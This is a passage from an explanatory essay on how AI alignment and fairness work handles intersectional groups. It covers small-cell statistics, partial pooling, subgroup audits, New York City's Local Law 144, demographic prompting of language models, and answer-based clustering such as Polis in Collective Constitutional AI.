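Other courts have accepted that the law protects Black women as a distinct group, and the appeals court in the General Motors case did not fully endorse the trial court's reasoning. Combined claims still seem to fail more often than other claims. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) quotes a study by law professor Minna Kotkin, who found in a sample of rulings made without a trial that employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of discrimination cases in general. Some of that gap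 may arise because people with weak cases add more claims.

Counting Black women separately can leave a group too small to prove discrimination, whereas General Motors won because the groups were too broad to show the harm. Crenshaw illustrates the problem of size with a case against Hughes Helicopters. The courts did not let the plaintiff, a Black woman named Moore, represent all women or all Black workers, so she had to prove discrimination with figures for Black women alone. Black women held at most 2.2% of the first-level supervisory jobs in the years at issue. But Hughes won because the court reasoned that promoting just two Black women would have given them their expected share, so the shortfall did not prove discrimination.

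### How quickly the cells multiply

AI researchers face the same difficulty with intersectional cells, the sets of people who share a combination of attributes. The seven categories of the 2024 federal standard, with multiple answers allowed, give $2^7 - 1 = 127$ possible answers. With three genders, five age bands and four levels of education, the number of cells is

$$127 \times 3 \times 5 \times 4 = 7{,}620$$

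A dataset of 1,500 people, the size of PRISM, has about 0.2 people per cell on average, but real people are spread less evenly. If nine in ten tick a single category, 1,350 people share 420 cells, or about three per cell. The other 150 are scattered over 7,200 cells, nearly all of which are empty.

Even a cell with 15 people says little. The usual margin of error for a percentage is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

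which is about 25 points either way when $n$ is 15. If nine of the 15 approve of some policy, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 85%. Bringing the margin down to five points takes about 385 people, and doing so for every cell would take 2.9 million.

Testing Crenshaw's claim is harder still. To find out whether Black women differ from what their race and sex would separately predict, a researcher has to compare four cells (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), and the result includes the sampling error from all four. With 15 people in each cell, the margin of error is about 51 points. A dataset barely large enough to describe a cell may therefore be too small to show that the combination matters.

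Wu and Bodhwani warn that a dataset with demographic fields may still include too few people for intersectional evaluation, and that a model's success on age and on gender does not show that it succeeds on combinations of the two. They recommend reporting the size of each intersectional group and comparing estimates for broad and narrow groups on the same questions. They also want tests to include questions on which groups agree, because a model that invents differences between small groups is amplifying stereotypes.

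### Quotas and merged groups

Recruiters often use quotas to try to avoid the problem, but most quotas apply to one attribute at a time. A panel of 100 people with 50 women and 12 Black members could include anywhere from 0 to 12 Black women. The panel in Sana and colleagues' sortition experiment met its quotas on seven attributes, each taken separately.

Raking, the usual way to weight a poll on several attributes at once, has the same weakness. If the sample has too few Black women, raking can reach the right totals for women and for Black people by giving more weight to white women and Black men. This doesn't distort the results if Black women answer much as their race and sex would separately predict, an assumption Crenshaw disputes. Organisers can set quotas for combinations instead, but a panel of 145 people cannot cover thousands of combinations, so they have to choose which few get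 a quota.

Researchers who have already collected their data often merge small groups. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, surveyed people who work in AI and received 796 complete responses. To protect anonymity, they excluded groups of fewer than 30 people from results that covered several employers. They combined smaller groups into "Other" where they could, and divided each attribute into a majority and a minority.

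The merged groups were large enough to analyze, but they are hard to interpret. The racial "majority" combined white, East Asian and South Asian respondents, which is sensible for the AI workforce but would make little sense in most other settings. Abdulsalam and colleagues defined majorities partly by power and status, so they counted men as the majority gender although only 239 respondents were men. When researchers merge groups, they assume that the members are alike in whatever the study measures.

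### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a tiny cell and ignoring it. The estimate for a cell $c$ is a weighted average of the cell's own result $\bar{y}_c$ and a prediction $m_c$ from larger groups:

$$\hat{\theta}_c = \lambda\,\bar{y}_c + (1-\lambda)\,m_c, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the cell, and the within-cell variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much they disagree. The between-cell variance $\tau^2$ measures how far cells usually lie from their predictions. The weight $\lambda$ on the cell's own data rises with $n$ and $\tau^2$.

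Suppose 10 Black women over 60 answer a yes-or-no question. The within-cell variance is 0.25, the highest possible for such a question, and the between-cell variance is 0.01, which means that cells typically lie about 10 points from their predictions. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.25/10} \approx 0.29$$

If 8 of the 10 say yes and the prediction from the larger groups is 50%, the estimate is 0.29 × 80% + 0.71 × 50%, or about 59%.

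| People in the cell | Weight on their own answers | Estimate if 80% say yes and the prediction is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 59% |
| 25 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | 74% |
| 400 | 94% | 78% |

Pooling cuts the typical error from about 16 points to about 8, averaged over many cells of 10 people each. But it does worst on unusual cells. If 80% of all Black women over 60 would say yes, the pooled estimate is about 21 points too low on average, while the raw figure has a typical error of 13 points.

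With these numbers, pooling makes the estimate less accurate for any cell whose true value lies more than about 21 points from its prediction. If the differences follow a bell curve, roughly one cell in 30 is that far away. A harm like the one in the General Motors case would put Black women among those cells, so pooling, which makes small groups measurable, can also erase the difference Crenshaw described.

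Statisticians can reduce this effect by choosing which groups' answers an estimate draws on most. A simple model predicts the answers of Black women over 60 by adding separate effects for being Black, being a woman and being over 60. A better model also includes an effect for Black women of all ages, so the estimate for those over 60 draws on the answers of younger Black women before those of white women or Black men. This works only if someone thought to include that combination and the data contain enough Black women to estimate its effect. If the data include no Black women over 60, their estimate comes entirely from the model, though the published table may look as complete as it would with their answers.

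In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Google researchers Christopher Homan, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues used this kind of model to analyse 252 DICES raters' safety judgments on 1,340 chatbot conversations. They found strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Education also affected Indigenous raters' judgments differently from those of other groups.

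Partial pooling pulls the estimates for different groups closer together, so the differences that remain are less likely to be noise than differences between raw averages. But dividing 252 people by race, gender, age and education leaves only a handful in many groups. Each rater judged many conversations, which provides a lot of evidence about that rater but much less about other people with the same labels. The finding about Asian women also depended on the raters' detailed racial answers, because the five-group version of DICES combines South Asian and East Asian raters.

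### Searching for the subgroups a model fails

An auditor can search for the cells a model treats worst instead of estimating every cell. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu proposed this in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). They use "fairness gerrymandering" to describe a model that looks fair on each listed attribute but is unfair to some groups defined by several attributes. For example, a model that accepts only Black men and white women can have equal acceptance rates by race and by sex.

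The audit covers every group that a simple rule can define from a list of protected attributes. One algorithm searches for the group with the worst violation, another adjusts the model to reduce it, and the two repeat until no large violation remains. In theory, finding the worst group can take an impractical amount of computing, but an approximate method worked on real datasets.

The measure of a violation is where small groups lose out. A model passes if, for every group,

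$$\text{group's share of people} \times \text{gap from the overall rate} \le \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a tolerance that the auditor sets. In the invented company, Black women are 1% of the workforce and their layoff rate is 88 points above the average, so the product is 0.0088. With a tolerance of 0.01, a company that dismissed every Black woman would pass. There is a good statistical reason to multiply by size, since nobody can reliably measure a gap in a group with almost no data, but it means that the guarantee weakens as groups get smaller.

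Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. A reward model is calibrated if, among comparisons where it predicts a 70% chance that a person prefers response A, people prefer A about 70% of the time. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection as well as overall. A model that was overconfident about Black women's preferences would therefore fail, even if underconfidence about other groups balanced the error overall. Multicalibration, too, works only for groups above a minimum size.

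Both methods can search more combinations than any committee could list, but people still decide which combinations they search. If nobody recorded caste, neither method can find a combination that includes it. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) let users of their auditing software for medical imaging set the smallest group to consider and the largest number of attributes to combine. In one of their demonstrations, on chest X-rays, the test set covered only the five largest racial groups.

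Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Testing 7,620 cells at the usual 5% level would flag about 380 of them even if the model treated everyone alike. Software can correct for this by raising the standard of evidence as the number of tests grows, but then real harms to small groups become harder to confirm. Suppose a company lays off 12% of its workers, including all four members of some group. The chance of that happening to a given group by luck is about 1 in 5,000, which is convincing evidence if the auditor tested four groups but not if they tested 7,620.

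Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with people who differ on every attribute that defines it. Their software would compare women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, leaving out young men and older women. In the invented company, it would compare Black women with white men, and the difference would be obvious. But the difference would look the same if the company had laid off every woman regardless of race, so the test can identify a harmed group without showing that the harm depends on the combination of race and gender.

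### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires a basic intersectional audit of software that largely decides which candidates an employer hires or promotes. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations.

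To calculate a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides the share of the group that the software selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories come from the federal form on which large employers report their staff. It lists two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups, which combine into 14 groups.

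One of the rule's examples shows why the combined figures are useful. An employer's software scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women. The separate results don't reveal that low ratio, though it is very uncertain because only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median.

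However, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the rule's examples, with 2,571 applicants, three groups are that small: Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, and Native American or Alaska Native men and women. The 17 Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest ratio, 0.789. Without the three groups, the lowest is 0.806, for Black men. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but federal guidelines have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the exemption could raise an employer's lowest reported ratio above that threshold.

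The published summary must still give the number of people left out, their selection rate and the auditor's reason. Anyone can then calculate the missing ratio, so the exemption is less of a loophole than it may seem. Caution is also reasonable with a group this small, because the software selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though the margin of error for its rate is only about two points. Among the 168 applicants in the "culture fit" example, the four Pacific Islander men make up more than 2%, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have become the standard for every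 other group, and all the other impact ratios would have fallen by a quarter. It would make more sense to set a minimum number of people and report a margin of error for each ratio.

The law also leaves out age and disability because the federal form does, so an audit can't reveal a harm specific to older Black women. Auditors don't have to do more than count the people whose sex or race is unknown, and there are 250 of them in the larger example. If the federal government carries out the proposal to stop requiring the form from employers, the city's rule would still use it to define groups.

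Enforcement has been weak so far. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

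Stricter enforcement looks likely because the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois takes a more direct approach. Its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt 2026), whereas New York City's law mainly requires employers to measure and publish.

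### Asking a model to answer for a narrow group

When there is too little human data on a narrow group, developers may describe the group to a language model and use its answers instead. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested how well this works as the description includes more attributes. They used five datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness, and asked five open models how a person with given attributes would rate each text. They tried every combination of the recorded attributes, from one attribute to as many as nine.

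Agreement with the human ratings usually peaked when the prompt gave one to three of the rater's attributes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Mistral-7B's score on toxicity rose from 0.276 with no description of the rater to 0.323 when the prompt included the rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. No model did best with all eight attributes. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no description, and adding race alone cut one model's score from 0.244 to 0.101.

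One exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which improved on a task about emotions only with certain combinations of four or five attributes, and only slightly (57.2% correct against 56.0%).

Part of the pattern may come from how Kamruzzaman and colleagues summarise it, which is by plotting the best score for each number of attributes. With eight attributes there are 56 possible sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 tries will tend to beat a single try even if the number of attributes makes no difference. This can't explain the whole pattern, because there are 70 sets of four and they generally did no better than the smaller sets. The models were also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle long descriptions better.

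The result is still a warning against relying on prompts to represent intersectional cells. The models mostly did worse with a full description of a rater than with a partial one, even though a model that combined the attributes correctly should do at least as well with the extra information. Including the attributes that most influenced human ratings did not reliably help either. The researchers suggest that a label helps when the groups within an attribute react to the same words in similar ways, and can mislead when they react in opposite ways.

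Training on real answers helps, though apparently not equally for everyone. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 1,466 South Koreans about true and false claims on COVID-19. They trained a model on the answers of 74 people and had it predict the other 1,392 people's answers from their personal details. One test measured how well the predictions reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best version scored 0.85 overall, but 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives.

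The conservative figure is based on 215 people, and its margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.65. Some of the drop is probably noise in the human answers, since links between characteristics are harder to measure in a small group, and Choi and colleagues call the gaps only suggestive. Each of these groups is also defined by a single attribute, so they are much broader than the intersecting groups that concerned Crenshaw. If the 74 people used for training resembled the rest, about 11 of them were conservatives, and perhaps two or three were conservative women over 55.

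## Identity labels compared with groups found in people's answers

With the methods described so far, researchers group people by identity, such as being a Black woman or living in France, and then check whether each group gives distinctive answers. Researchers can also group people by how similar their answers are, regardless of identity. The case for this is stronger if identity labels reveal little about what a person values.

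### How much a label reveals about a person

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the researchers used an uncensored model so that some responses would be objectionable.

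Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings and probably describe odds, in which case the differences are smaller than they sound. For example, if half of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

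People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, toxicity ratings scored 0.38 among both women and men. Scores across all groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

A difference between group averages can be real and still be almost useless for predicting individuals. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 52% of the other approve of a policy. A survey of 1,000 people from each would easily detect the difference. But the best guess for anyone in either group is "approves", which is right 56% of the time overall, so knowing a person's group doesn't improve the guess. The label does matter for a distributional model, which has to predict 60% approval in one group and 52% in the other.

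Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much labels help with individuals. They trained a language model to predict people's ratings, then tested it on people it had not seen. For each person the model received either no information, demographic details, some of the person's other ratings, or a "value profile", which is a short description of the person's values that another model had written from those ratings. The information in a description $R$ is the amount by which it reduces the average prediction loss:

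$$I(R) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

Here $Y$ is the rating, $X$ is the item rated, and $H$ is the loss, which measures the remaining uncertainty. In the two-group example, the label removes only about 0.5% of the uncertainty.

Demographic details generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement. Political affiliation was highly predictive in OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion polls, but a party label is itself partly a summary of someone's opinions. In the four larger datasets, people's own ratings helped most, and the value profiles kept over 70% of the information in those ratings. Unsurprisingly, earlier toxicity ratings predict later ones better than age or race does. But a developer has no ratings from a new user, who may be willing to state an age or a country.

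Even among demographic labels, country is often a poor choice. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ranked personal attributes by how well they predicted answers to the World Values Survey. For some values, religion, income or occupation mattered more than country. They then trained a model to predict 16 answers from 11 attributes, including these four. It was right 48.6% of the time for people with combinations of attributes that were not in its training data, about the same as GPT-4o (48.5%). Accuracy was lowest on the questions that divided people most, where pluralistic alignment matters most.

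Zhu and colleagues kept only "high-consensus" data, discarding answers on which people with the same 11 attributes disagreed. But only about a third of the sample had the same attributes as anyone else, so most of these groups were probably single people, whose answers would pass the filter without showing that any values were shared.

### What a model does with a single label

A label that predicts little could still help if a model used it carefully. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models and 43,402 human ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text was. They recorded the probability each model gave to each point on a five-point scale, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of a given group. Then they compared both sets of probabilities with that group's ratings.

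Without a label, the models were closest to white and college-educated raters. Adding a label improved 10 of the 11 base models, which have learned only to predict text. It helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models (the kind people use as chatbots), hurt five and left two unchanged.

That average combines opposite effects on different groups. In the instruction-tuned models, labels improved the match for white people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The match worsened most on ratings of offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from those raters' answers. For Black women, the drop was 0.087.

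| Rating and group | How far the group's ratings differed from the average | How far the label moved instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, produced one for women that did not exist, and moved in the wrong direction for Asian raters. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that labels help majority groups and hurt minorities. That is slightly too simple, because the match also worsened for people with graduate degrees and improved for people who had only finished high school. Each text averaged about six ratings, so the figures for any one group on any one text are noisy, but the main pattern held in two further checks. Tests by Kamruzzaman and colleagues showed that prompts combining many attributes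 have their own problems.

The earlier paper *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* helps explain where the stereotypes come from. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions when prompted to take on each identity.

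The models' answers often resembled those of outsiders imitating a group more than those of the group's members. This was most consistent for white people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of the group's members, but differences remained.

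The models' answers for each group also varied less than those of real members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce a 70–30 split in women's answers. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (spread evenly). Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27.

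Training a model on a group's own ratings avoids relying on what the model associates with the group's label, but the effect can be modest. In the study by Ali and colleagues, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters made a bigger difference. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on only the majority's rating of each response reduced it by 0.158. Averaging the ratings of each response reduced it by 0.229, so the advantage over majority voting probably doesn't come only from having more data.

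### How Polis finds groups in votes

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, is the best-known attempt to build a model from groups found in people's answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write a constitution for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own.

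The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add statements after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. At most about one cell in seven contains a vote, because nobody had to vote on everything. Principal component analysis then reduces each row to two numbers. It finds the direction in which people's votes differ most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation. The two numbers place each person on a map, where people who voted alike are usually close together.

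Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the map into clusters. For two clusters, it places two provisional centres and assigns each person to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster. The project found two clusters, which the published chart shows as 708 and 386 people. That makes 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants reported in the text.

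Finally, each statement receives a score known as group-informed or group-aware consensus. This is the product of the rates of agreement in the clusters:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement backed by 95% of the larger cluster and 60% of the smaller one has about 83% support overall but scores only 0.57, while one backed by 86% of each cluster scores 0.74. The project kept the highest-scoring statements until they contained 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which in effect set a minimum score of 0.723.

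Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This is encouraging for public input in general, but not evidence for clustering. To test clustering, the researchers would have needed a third model trained on the statements with the most support overall.

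### Clusters in preference learning

Polis needs many people to vote on the same statements. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by using value profiles as cluster centres. Their method takes 100 profiles and calculates how well each one predicts every person's ratings. It then searches for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best predicts everyone's ratings when each person is assigned to the profile that predicts theirs best. The method assigns new people to a cluster using a few of their own ratings.

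With two clusters, the method kept 60% of the usable information about raters in DICES, the dataset on chatbot safety, and 51% in OpinionQA. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute, with the same number of groups or fewer. Two clusters did better than grouping raters by country in DICES, and four did better than grouping them by political ideology in OpinionQA.

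In OpinionQA, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the method had no access to political labels. But in DICES, the clusters cut across every demographic group almost evenly, and mainly separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people more sensitive to possible harm. This is compatible with the combined effects of race and gender that Homan and colleagues found in DICES, since groups can differ on average without those differences being the main source of disagreement.

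Clusters can also enter the training of the language model itself. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, modify a common training method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response counts as good or bad relative to the others. The modified method, P-GRPO, compares each response with the rewards that the user's group $p$ has produced throughout training:

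$$\tilde{A} = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the response, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If responses for a group usually earn 0.3, a response that earns 0.5 counts as a success, even though 0.5 would be poor for a group that is easier to please.

One task was to predict which of several films a person would watch next. The method was 75.7% accurate, compared with 71.9% for ordinary GRPO. The researchers then replaced some of the group labels with random ones, and separately varied the number of groups.

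| Share of random labels (10 groups) | Accuracy | | Number of groups | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | | 1 | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| 25% | 75.2% | | 10 | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 50% | 74.3% | | 20 | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| 75% | 73.9% | | 25 | 76.1% | 9.4 points |
| 100% | 72.0% | | 50 | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

The method tolerates some errors in the labels, since accuracy fell by only half a point when a quarter of them were random and by 1.4 points when half were. The best number of groups is less clear. Fully random labels should give about the same result as a single group, but the two differ by a point, so differences of half a point between 10, 20 and 25 groups may be noise. The gap between the best and worst groups also isn't strictly comparable across different numbers of groups. Dividing people into 50 groups makes each group smaller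 and its accuracy more variable, which widens the gap even if the model has not become less fair.

These film tests are also weaker evidence for answer-based groups than they appear, because the algorithm formed its clusters from people's age, gender and occupation, not their taste in films. In a music test that did cluster people by listening history, the benefit was small. Two AI judges preferred the P-GRPO model's answers to the ordinary model's in only 50% to 56% of comparisons.

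### Who draws a cluster's boundary

The people who run a project decide what a clustering algorithm can find, although clusters can seem more objective than census categories because nobody lists the groups in advance.

Researchers who look for groups in people's answers still influence which groups they find, because they choose the questions. If a survey has ten questions about taxes and one about religion, the main division it finds will probably be about taxes. In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable, but it meant that disagreement over whether AI should report people to the police could not affect the clusters. Huang and colleagues think the statements they wrote to start the process made little difference, since participants added so many others.

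Researchers choose the participants. The project excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. It balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company's tools did not cover race, so nobody can check how Black or Asian participants were divided between the two clusters.

Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between people. In the film test, Wang, Peters and colleagues encoded each age band as a separate yes-or-no feature, so a 24-year-old was as far from a 25-year-old as from a 60-year-old. Using age in years would have placed the 24-year-old close to the 25-year-old and might well have put them in the same group.

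The number of clusters also affects the outcome. A statement with 86% support in every cluster scores 0.74 with two clusters, 0.64 with three and 0.55 with four. Under a fixed threshold of 0.723, finding a third cluster would remove the statement even if nobody changed their vote. Software can choose the number of clusters that separates people most cleanly, but clean separation is a different goal from fairness.

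### Detecting segregation instead of recording race

Groups could also be found in data about people's circumstances. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, propose this as a way out of a dilemma. A system that ignores race tends to reproduce racial inequality, but one that uses official racial categories to correct for it treats those categories as natural when, they argue, the United States created them to rank people.

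They propose looking for segregation directly. Each person has a list of features concerning appearance, social class and national origin. The method adds up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood, then uses principal component analysis to find the combination on which neighbourhoods differ most. People who score above a threshold on that combination form one group, and everyone else forms another. A fairness method can then treat these groups as it would normally treat official racial categories. A second version uses data on who knows whom, and adds up the features of each connected pair instead of each neighbourhood.

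This method has an advantage over a fixed list because it can adapt to the place and the time. If a city segregated people along a line that no census recognised, the method might reveal it. But it might also find that neighbourhoods differ most by wealth, and miss racial segregation among people with similar incomes. Benthall and Haynes had not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that the groups it finds may not match recognisable racial ones. They suggest checking the results against people's recorded race, so validating the method would still require official categories.

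The proposal also requires more sensitive data than a tick box does. It suggests photographs as a possible source of information about appearance. A person or program would then judge people's features without asking them, which is a form of ascription even if nobody names a race.

Avoiding a group's name does not prevent discrimination, either. Facebook once let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with. Facebook said this was not the same as race, but ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian users from housing advertisements, which is illegal in the United States. Facebook then withdrew the feature.

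### What clusters lack

A cluster usually has no name that its members would recognise. The clusters in Collective Constitutional AI were called "Group A" and "Group B", and participants had no reason to know which one they were in. The value-profile clusters have readable descriptions, but a language model wrote them. In Brubaker's terms, a cluster is a category with hardly any groupness. No organisation speaks for people with a high tolerance for offensive language, whereas the National Congress of American Indians could tell the US government what was wrong with its definition. Clusters may also change when the questions change, which makes it hard to tell whether a model serves the same people better than it did last year.

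Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex and religion, not membership in a cluster. New York City's audits of hiring software use the categories on a federal form, and an employer could not replace those categories with clusters and still comply. If a model treated a mostly Black cluster badly, people in that cluster might have a legal claim, but they would need data on race to support it.

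The most serious problem concerns minorities whose members share a harm but not a general outlook. Suppose 5% of the participants in a Polis discussion are deaf and are spread evenly over two clusters. Every deaf participant disagrees with a proposal that the AI should answer aloud whenever possible, and everyone else agrees. Support is 95% in each cluster, so the statement scores 0.90 and easily enters the constitution. It would have scored zero if deaf people had been their own group. Under the project's threshold, even a unanimous minority of 14% would fail to block a statement that everyone else supported if its members were spread evenly over the clusters.

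*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The consensus score limits this, because a cluster that mostly rejects a statement can block it. But the score protects only the minorities that the algorithm finds, and principal component analysis tends to miss small ones. A group that differs from everyone else on two or three of the 275 statements contributes little to the main directions of disagreement.

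Identity labels can protect deaf users from a harm that affects nearly all of them, but they don't reliably predict whether a particular deaf user wants blunt or gentle answers. Groups found in people's answers are better for predicting what a person will prefer. Labels are the better choice for checking whether a system harms people who share a circumstance, and where the law requires them.

### Combining labels and clusters

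Developers can use both identity labels and groups found in people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues found that combining a value profile with demographic details generally predicted ratings best, so each contained information the other lacked. They also recommend collecting demographic details to check for disparities between groups, even where value profiles predict ratings better.

One way to combine the two is to use clusters for training and identity labels for auditing. The organisers of a project like Collective Constitutional AI could keep its consensus score but also require that most members of each listed group agree with a statement. In the deaf example, the statement would fail. The organisers would have to ask about deafness first, and they would need more votes from deaf participants. If 50 of 1,000 participants were deaf and each person voted on about one statement in seven,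 a typical statement would have only seven votes from deaf people. The organisers could get more by asking every member of a small group to vote on the statements most likely to affect them.

A developer could also put identities and clusters on the same list, using Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm for overlapping groups to seek a guarantee for women, for people over 60 and for each value-profile cluster at once. But the system could not apply a cluster's guarantee to a new user, who has not yet given the answers that would place them in a cluster.

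For new users, a system could begin with whatever they choose to reveal about themselves and rely more on their answers as these accumulate, much as partial pooling gives more weight to a cell as it grows. A label would then affect only the first few conversations, which limits how long a stereotype can last. The drawback is privacy, because a profile of someone's values may be more revealing than their age or race. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, and Wang, Peters and colleagues recommend that users be able to see their group, change it or opt out. Readable profiles are easier to correct than Polis clusters, because a user can edit a sentence such as "dislikes profanity" but not a position on a map.

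## Who has the authority to define groups and place people in them

A user who can edit a profile controls only which group the system puts them in. Someone else still decides which groups are on the list and how to define each one. Governments, experts, the groups themselves, individuals and AI developers all have some claim to make these decisions.

### Five claimants

A government has a good claim to set the list of groups when it needs data on them to enforce a law. Officials can compare employers only if all employers use the same categories, and voters and courts can hold the government to account for its choice. But the claim depends on the purpose. Bhatnagar's *Identifying the Identified* describes how the US Supreme Court in 1964 rejected a law that separated voting and property records by race, because the law did nothing except classify people. By the end of the decade, federal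 rules required employers to keep racial records so that officials could check for discrimination. The main objection to state control is that a later government can use the same list to harm people, as Rwanda's did.

Experts can find out whether people understand a question, or whether two groups answer so differently that merging them would mislead, but they can't learn from data which differences ought to matter. The ethnologists who shortened Yunnan's list of nationalities sometimes merged peoples because they thought those peoples could become one, which was a political judgment.

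Members of a group usually know best what its name means, and they suffer most from a bad definition. But somebody has to speak for the group, and the people who do so may ignore or exclude its weaker members.

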